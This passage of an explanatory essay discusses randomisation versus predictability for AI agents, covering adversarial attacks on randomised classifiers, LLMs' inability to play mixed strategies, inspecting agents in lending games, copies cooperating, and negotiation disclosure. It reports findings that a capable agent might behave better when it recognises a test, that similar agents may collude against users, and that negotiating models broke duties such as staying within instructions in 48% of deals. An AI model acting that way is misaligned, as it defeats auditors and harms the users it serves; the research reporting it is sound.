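Some stock exchanges, including London's, end their auctions at a random moment within a short window. A trader who wants to distort the closing price wants to place a large order at the last moment, so that nobody has time to respond. If the window lasts 30 seconds and the trader waits until 20 seconds into it, there is a two-in-three chance that the auction has already ended. Placing the order before the window opens gives other traders at least 15 seconds to respond, on average.

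Varying when traders act can also make crashes less likely, as in Wang and Saxena's simulated market.

Some currency-trading platforms have added random delays of a few milliseconds to orders to reduce the advantage of speed. If a platform delays each order by a random 0 to 60 milliseconds, a trader who is one millisecond faster than a rival wins about 52% of the races between them, instead of all of them.

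But if every order gets its own random delay, the faster trader can split one order into ten. At least one of the ten will then beat the rival's single order about 92% of the time. This is the same weakness that lets a shop defeat random checks by repeating an offer. The platform can fix it by giving all of a trader's orders the same delay in each race.

### Classifiers that choose at random

Much of the theory about randomness in machine learning concerns image classifiers. An attacker changes an image slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it.

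Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, treat this as a game between a classifier and an attacker. They prove that if the attacker is penalised even slightly for changing images, the game has no stable outcome in which both sides use fixed strategies. They also prove that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a mixture labelled 55% of images correctly under a strong attack, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained on attacked images, the usual defence.

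Randomness helps when an attack that fools one model doesn't fool another. Suppose an attacker can fool either of two classifiers but can't find a single change to an image that fools both. If the defender picks a classifier at random for each image, the attack works only half the time. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) proves a general version of this result for the worst case, and notes that randomness has no advantage in average performance on ordinary data.

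If one change fools both classifiers, choosing between them at random doesn't help. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes how attackers can search for such changes. The attacker adjusts an image until it works against nearly all of a moderate number of random draws, and the image will then often work against a new draw too. A defence with billions of possible random settings may therefore be no harder to beat than one with a few dozen. As with variants of an assistant, how often an attack transfers from one setting to another matters more than the number of settings.

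Choosing a classifier at random has one advantage over averaging the outputs of several. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) shows that a random mixture is never easier to attack than its weakest member, while an averaged classifier can be easier to attack than any of its members.

### Blurring the line that people aim for

Randomness can also discourage people from gaming a decision rule. Suppose an assistant buys only from shops with a quality score of at least 80. Being accepted is worth $10 to a shop, and inflating its score costs $1 a point. Any shop that scores between 70 and 80 will inflate its score to 80. The assistant could raise its cutoff to 90, but then honest shops that score in the 80s would have to inflate their scores too.

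The assistant could instead accept shops at random, with a chance that rises steadily from 0% at a score of 70 to 100% at 90. Each extra point raises a shop's chance by 5 percentage points, which is worth 50 cents. Since faking a point costs $1, no shop inflates its score.

However, the assistant then has a reason to abandon the random rule. If all the scores are honest, it could make fewer mistakes by returning to a sharp cutoff at 80. Shops that expect this will start inflating their scores again. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) proves that this instability arises in many natural cases. Whenever a random rule based on a single measure is more accurate than the best fixed rule, the decision-maker would gain by abandoning the random rule.

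The paper proposes making the information itself noisy, for example by restricting what the decision-maker can see. An assistant that sees only a rough version of each score can't apply a sharp cutoff to the true score, so shops have less reason to expect one. The noise works as a commitment, and the paper finds that it can improve both accuracy and fairness.

### Can language models choose at random?

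LLMs usually settle on one action and repeat it instead of playing a mixed strategy, even though they sample their words at random.

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the probability of "1" was 49%, the models answered "0" almost every time. Raising the temperature of Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum made almost no difference. The models often worked out the correct probabilities for a problem and then failed to follow them. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found the same failure when models imitated survey respondents.

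Training models to follow instructions seems to make them easier to exploit. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared versions of Llama 3.1 before and after such training. Each version played against a program that could see the probabilities of the model's next move. In rock-paper-scissors, where a perfectly random player would win as often as it lost, the large base model (the version before this training) lost 15 more games than it won per 100. Meta's instruction-trained version lost 50 more than it won. In a hiding game that a random player would win about 86% of the time, the base model won 76% of games and the instruction-trained version won 31%.

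*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six newer models and gave them a random number generator in some trials. In the simplest task, a model had to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. Without the generator, four of the six always chose the more likely letter when the probabilities were unequal, and the other two nearly always did. With the generator, all six came close to the stated probabilities.

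Showing the models their earlier choices was a poor substitute. When the probabilities were equal, five of the six models switched letters between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time. Each letter came up about as often as it should have, but a rival could usually predict each choice from the one before.

In a second task, the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. They played a version of matching pennies with these prizes, the model's listed first:

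| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Model plays Top** | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| **Model plays Bottom** | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

The model should play Top only half of the time, despite the $80 prize. The opponent then earns an average of $15 whatever they do. Without the generator, the six models played Top in 95% to 99.7% of trials. An opponent who knows this will play Right and earn close to $20. People made the same mistake in an earlier experiment, playing Top 96% of the time. Many models calculated the right mixture before choosing. One replied that it should flip a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top.

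Foster measured how much an opponent could gain by using half of a model's choices to predict the other half. The table shows the gain across all versions of the game, as a percentage of what the opponent would earn against perfect play.

| Model | No generator | Generator available |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% |
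| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% |

With the random number generator, the gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the other models often didn't use it when it mattered. Gemma 4 asked for a random number in 98% of decisions when the prizes were balanced, but in only 7% when the prize for Top was larger. In the game with the $80 prize, two copies of Gemma 4 still made the same choice 98% of the time.

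A vendor can avoid this problem by having ordinary software calculate the probabilities and make the draw, leaving the LLM only to carry out the result. But the software needs the value of each outcome to both sides as input, and in most trade the vendor can only estimate that. In the warehouse example, a guard who wrongly believed the warehouses were equally valuable would guard each equally often and do worse than with no randomness.

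Models can also produce some randomness without a tool. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, told models to write a random string of characters, then use it to choose. A model might convert the characters to numbers, add them up, and choose heads if the total is even. The total can be much less biased than the individual characters. If each character's number is even 60% of the time, independently of the others, the total of five characters is even 50.02% of the time. With this method, DeepSeek-R1 matched its target probabilities about as well as a random number generator did, and roughly broke even at rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to find patterns in an opponent's moves.

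Those programs could see earlier moves, but they couldn't run their own copies of the model. The method fails if the model keeps writing the same string, as some models do with passwords. If one string came up 36% of the time and the other strings were evenly split between heads and tails, an attacker with a copy of the model could correctly guess the choice 68% of the time.

Models also don't reliably recognise when they should be random. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that whether they did depended on the model and the wording of its instructions. Even strong models stopped randomising against weaker opponents and tried to exploit the opponents' patterns. A rival could exploit this by playing badly at first, then changing strategy once the model had become predictable.

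### What randomness costs

A random policy sometimes fails to choose the best action. Suppose the best kettle is worth $2 more to a user than the second best, and the assistant picks the second best in 20% of purchases. The user then loses an average of 40 cents per purchase, even if nobody is trying to exploit the assistant. Choosing at random between two nearly equal kettles costs the user almost nothing, so the vendor could randomize only close decisions or which checks the assistant runs.

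Randomness also means treating similar cases differently, which is hard to defend when a decision matters a lot to someone. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* notes that some jurisdictions require college admissions rules to be deterministic. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) recommends that a classifier always give the same input the same label in critical decisions. The paper proves that a developer can make a random classifier consistent by drawing its noise in advance and reusing it, with little loss of robustness against a limited set of attacks. An attacker who can test the classifier repeatedly may still learn which inputs it always gets wrong.

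Random behaviour is also harder to audit. If a trick works on a quarter of attempts, an auditor who tries it once will miss it 75% of the time, and needs 11 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends testing a system with its randomness fixed first, then switching the randomness back on to see how much it helps. A vendor can keep a private record of every random draw so an auditor can later check whether a bad decision came from chance or from a fault.

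### When a lottery is fairer

Some decisions may be better made at random even if nobody is trying to exploit them. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) builds on the philosopher John Broome's argument that when several people have a claim to something scarce, a lottery respects the claims of those who miss out because it gave them a chance. If an algorithm always picks the highest score, a candidate who comes second by one point has no chance. If many employers reject the same candidate because they use the same algorithm, none of them will learn how well that person would have done.

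A hiring lottery needs a separate draw for each employer to keep candidates from being rejected everywhere. Suppose ten employers each give a candidate a 40% chance of an offer. The candidate gets no offers about 0.6% of the time if each employer makes its own draw, but 60% of the time if all ten rely on a single draw from the same vendor.

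## When does it pay to be predictable?

Hiding how an AI agent will act protects its user from exploitation but also makes honest partners less willing to deal with the agent. Predictability matters most when both sides could gain from a deal and one has to trust the other first.

### Lending money to an AI agent

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game. Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose AI agent can use it to make a $40,000 profit. The agent then either splits the profit with Alice or steals her money. The table shows each side's gain in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

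| | Agent is honest | Agent steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice lends** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice lends, Bob earns more from an agent that steals than from an honest one. Alice expects this, so she doesn't lend, even though both would prefer an honest deal. Not lending is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side could gain by changing its own policy alone.

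Now suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to inspect the agent and learn exactly what it will do. She still can't rely on Bob to always supply an honest agent. If he did, she would save the $2,000 by lending without inspecting, and he would then switch to a dishonest one. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) shows that both sides instead settle on mixed strategies.

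If the agent steals with probability *d*, Alice earns, in thousands of dollars, 20 − 120*d* by lending without inspecting and 20(1 − *d*) − 2 by inspecting first. These are equal when *d* is 2%. If Alice inspects with probability *s*, Bob earns 100(1 − *s*) with a dishonest agent and 20 with an honest one. These are equal when *s* is 80%. At these probabilities, Alice gains $17,600 on average and Bob gains $20,000.

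Alice needs to inspect 80% of the time to deter Bob, whatever inspection costs. But if the cost fell to $1,000, Bob's agent would steal only 1% of the time. If it rose above about $16,700, Alice would go back to walking away.

A shared policy can make inspection very cheap, because one test can inform everyone who deals with any copy. If a million users share the cost of a $2,000 test, each pays a fifth of a cent. If the vendor splits its system into 40 variants, users need 40 tests.

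### When inspection reveals only the odds

An agent that chooses at random can hide its next action even from someone who has a complete copy of it. Alice would learn only how often the agent is honest, not whether it will be honest this time. That uncertainty ruins the deal here, although it protects Odd in matching pennies.

If the agent is honest with probability *p*, lending earns Alice 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 120*p* − 100, in thousands of dollars. This is above zero only if *p* is more than 5/6. Bob can therefore replace a fully honest agent with one that is honest just over 5/6 of the time, and Alice will still be willing to lend after inspecting it. His average gain rises from $20,000 to about $33,300. Hers falls to almost nothing, which doesn't cover the $2,000 she paid for the inspection. So she has no reason to inspect, Bob has no reason to be honest, and Alice again refuses to lend.

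Bob has less room to cheat if Alice can trust him partially. In the paper's example, she does this by using a safer but more heavily taxed banking system. Each side then gains 10 if the agent is honest. If it steals, Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25. Partial trust earns Alice 35*p* − 25, so she prefers full trust only if

120*p* − 100 > 35*p* − 25, which gives *p* > 75/85, or about 88.2%.

If Bob's agent is less than 88.2% honest, Alice switches to partial trust, and Bob's average gain drops from $29,400 to about $11,800. He therefore does best at 88.2%, which leaves Alice an average gain of about $5,900 before the cost of inspection.

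If an inspection costs $2,000, there is an equilibrium in which Bob supplies this agent with 92% probability and an agent that always steals with 8% probability. Alice inspects 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust.

| What Alice can do | Alice's average gain | Bob's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lend or walk away | $0 | $0 |
| Learn the agent's exact action | $17,600 | $20,000 |
| Learn only its probabilities | $0 | $0 |
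| Learn only its probabilities, with partial trust available | $3,400 | $17,200 |

Partial trust helps only if it reduces Alice's possible loss by more than it reduces her possible profit. Lending half as much would halve both, so Bob could still go down to 83.3%. Inspection also has to cost less here, under about $4,800. Even when a good equilibrium exists, the one in which Alice walks away remains, so the two sides may never reach the good one.

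### How far the results extend

Both papers prove more general results. According to the 2023 paper, when lack of trust is the only obstacle to an outcome that is better for both sides, inspecting the agent's exact action makes such an outcome possible if the inspection uses few enough resources. The result covers all games where both sides would gain if the agent could commit to one action, except some with tied payoffs.

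Learning only the probabilities is less useful. The 2024 paper proves that it never makes both sides better off if the agent sees the other side's move before acting, like a borrower who already has the money. It can help when there are several levels of trust to choose from, or when the two sides must also agree on one of several possible deals. No simple rule covers all games, because working out whether inspection helps is computationally hard in general.

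Inspection can also do harm. In games like matching pennies, it never helps the inspected side, and it can even prevent a deal that both sides want. Suppose Bob's agent will put his share of the profit in an account and choose the password. If Alice can predict the password, she can steal the money, so Bob refuses to deal with her. If she can learn only the probability of each password, choosing one at random keeps his money safe. An agent should therefore let others predict that it will keep its promises, but not which passwords it will choose.

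All of this assumes that Alice inspects the same agent she later deals with. Kovařík and colleagues warned in 2023 that Bob might show her false code or change the code afterwards, and that a capable agent might recognise a test and behave better during it.

### When copies gain by matching

Copies of one policy have an advantage when they need to make the same choice. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes a game in which two players earn points only if they choose the same colour. Yellow, blue and green are worth 12 points and red is worth 10. Players who pick at random among the three best colours match a third of the time and average 4 points, so they would do better to choose red. Two copies of a policy that always picks yellow would earn 12.

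Copies may also find it easier to cooperate when each could gain by cheating the other. Suppose two agents earn $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns $3 and the other earns nothing. Cheating earns more whatever the other agent does. But suppose both are cheating, and if one switches to cooperating, the other also switches with probability *b*, which is 1 for exact copies. Switching then earns $2*b* on average, which is more than the $1 from continuing to cheat if *b* is above one half.

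This reasoning is controversial, because an agent's choice doesn't cause its copy to choose the same thing. Causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of a choice, recommends cheating even against an exact copy.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine LLMs in this kind of game, known as the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%. Six models always cheated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, first reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always cheated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%. Each figure comes from only ten trials.

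In a follow-up test, three of five models still gave weight to a similarity score after being told that it came from coin tosses or dice rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely ignored it. A dishonest agent could therefore exploit some models by claiming to be similar, winning their cooperation, and cheating. Cooperation between copies can also hurt other people, as when two sellers' agents keep prices high. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties.

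### When copies need different roles

Copies of an agent lose in games where they would do better by acting differently from each other. Karuturi and colleagues prove that learning can trap copies in a bad outcome in such games. If two agents start out identical and learn in the same way, every update changes both equally, so they never take different roles.

In the earlier example of two assistants and two shops with one kettle each, suppose that buying from shop A saves the user $4 and buying from shop B saves $3. If both assistants go to the same shop, each has an even chance of getting the kettle, and the other gets nothing. If each goes to A with probability *q*, the average savings are

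- from going to A: 4(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 4 − 2*q*
- from going to B: 3*q* + 1.5(1 − *q*) = 1.5 + 1.5*q*.

These are equal when *q* is 5/7, or about 71%, so two identical learners stop there and save $2.57 each on average. If they went to different shops, they would save an average of $3.50.

A difference between the assistants could help them get out of this situation. If one went to A slightly more often, the other would gain by going to B more often, which would make A more attractive to the first. Karuturi and colleagues find that the difference has to exceed a threshold, so superficial variety may not be enough. They report similar losses in experiments with simple learning agents, LLMs, and simulated firms that choose how much to produce.

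Identical agents can sometimes settle on different choices. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) models two agents that can each stay where they are or explore for a better reward. In some conditions, the stable outcome is for one to stay while the other explores. Whether a pair reaches that outcome depends on how the agents adjust over time. The result is less encouraging for copies of a deployed assistant if the vendor trains one model and sends every copy the same update, because the copies then can't develop separately.

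The vendor could solve this problem with a single model by sending assistants with odd account numbers to one shop and those with even numbers to the other. More generally, Ballestero and colleagues point out that identical players need a cue that distinguishes them, like a name, to coordinate on different choices. Without one, they can only randomise, which works better when there are more options. Two copies that choose uniformly among ten equally good shops will pick the same one only 10% of the time.

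The losses may also be modest in some markets. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the total welfare a hiring market can lose when employers act selfishly on shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. That result doesn't cover an attacker who exploits the shared advice.

### Testing, certification and appeals

A stable policy is also easier to audit. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that an assistant makes a certain mistake in fewer than one purchase in 1,000. About 3,000 test purchases without the mistake would be enough, because an assistant with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing. That result would apply to every copy running the same policy, whereas testing 40 variants would take about 120,000 purchases. The regulator would also have to repeat the tests whenever the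 vendor changed the policy.

Stability also helps people challenge a decision. If an insurer's AI system rejects a claim, the customer can submit the same claim with one detail changed. If the system then accepts it, that detail made the difference. If the system is partly random, the different result might be due to chance, so the customer would have to repeat the test many times.

The same tests help attackers. A vendor can limit this by giving auditors many more attempts than it allows the public.

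An agent can get a good result for the user and still behave improperly. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, turned five duties from US agency law into rules that a program can check from a record of each negotiation. The duties include staying within the user's instructions, asking for consent when required, and keeping private information secret. Liu tested 17 openly available models on refunds, bills, sales and similar disputes. They broke at least one duty in 48% of the agreements they reached. The models negotiated with a scripted opponent, but a regulator could apply similar checks to records of real deals.

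### What to publish and what to keep private

A vendor can publish its agent's commitments without revealing everything the agent knows. Glass (2026) tested how well published commitments work in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. One player reads the other player's written strategy, then decides whether to share a sum of money equally or keep all of it. An LLM worked out what each of nine strategies would do against the others. The strategy that shared only with players who would share with it came first. The one that always shared came second to last, and the one that never shared came last.

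A cooperative strategy still has to be easy to understand. In this game, one share received makes up for about five shares given, so a player loses much more by being mistaken for selfish than by mistakenly sharing with a selfish player. The pool had only nine strategies, and a different mix might produce a different ranking.

In a negotiation, openness should have limits. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would pay up to $1,000. Suppose the item is a bicycle, and its seller would accept as little as $400. The price they agree on determines how they split the $600 between their limits.

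The buyer's agent can safely promise not to lie, to pay for anything it agrees to buy, and to get its user's consent when required. These promises make it a better trading partner without revealing what the user would pay. If it also reveals the $1,000 limit, the seller can ask for exactly that and keep the whole $600. In Liu's tests, a simple rule-based agent got 70% of the best available gain on average. When Liu added one sentence that revealed the user's limit, the agent got nothing. Liu programmed the opponent to exploit such information fully, which current LLM negotiators often fail to do. But many agents do disclose the limit, in 2% to 80% of negotiations depending on the model.

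A shared policy makes it hard to keep tactics private. If the agent always opens at half its user's limit, a seller who has practised against a copy of it can infer from a $500 offer that the user would pay $1,000. The agent could instead base its opening offer on the usual price of similar bicycles. Its later offers should also reveal as little as possible about the limit, even to a seller who knows exactly how the agent bargains.

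The agent could also publish a lower limit and keep to it. Suppose the seller's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be anywhere from $400 to $1,000, and any seller who can accept the published limit charges exactly that. With a limit of $700, the agent buys the bicycle half the time and saves its user $300 when it does, for an average gain of $150. No other limit does better in this example. A shared policy makes the commitment more believable, because sellers can learn from other copies that the agent does walk away, though they would also soon discover a bluff. However, the user loses every deal with a seller whose lowest acceptable price is between $700 and $1,000.

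More openness can help or hurt, depending on the model. Instead of revealing both sides' exact values, a trusted intermediary could tell them only that some price would suit them both. Erdogan and colleagues compared the two approaches, scoring each negotiation from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal split. Revealing exact values raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17.

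Cryptography may eventually allow an agent to prove that it follows a rule without publishing the rule. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) shows how the organiser of an auction, for example, can commit to hidden rules and let bidders verify both the rules' properties and the outcome. The method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why. Proving such things about an LLM would be much harder, because nobody can write down its policy as a short set of rules. A vendor could more easily apply the method to a small program that checks the LLM's offers against the user's limits.
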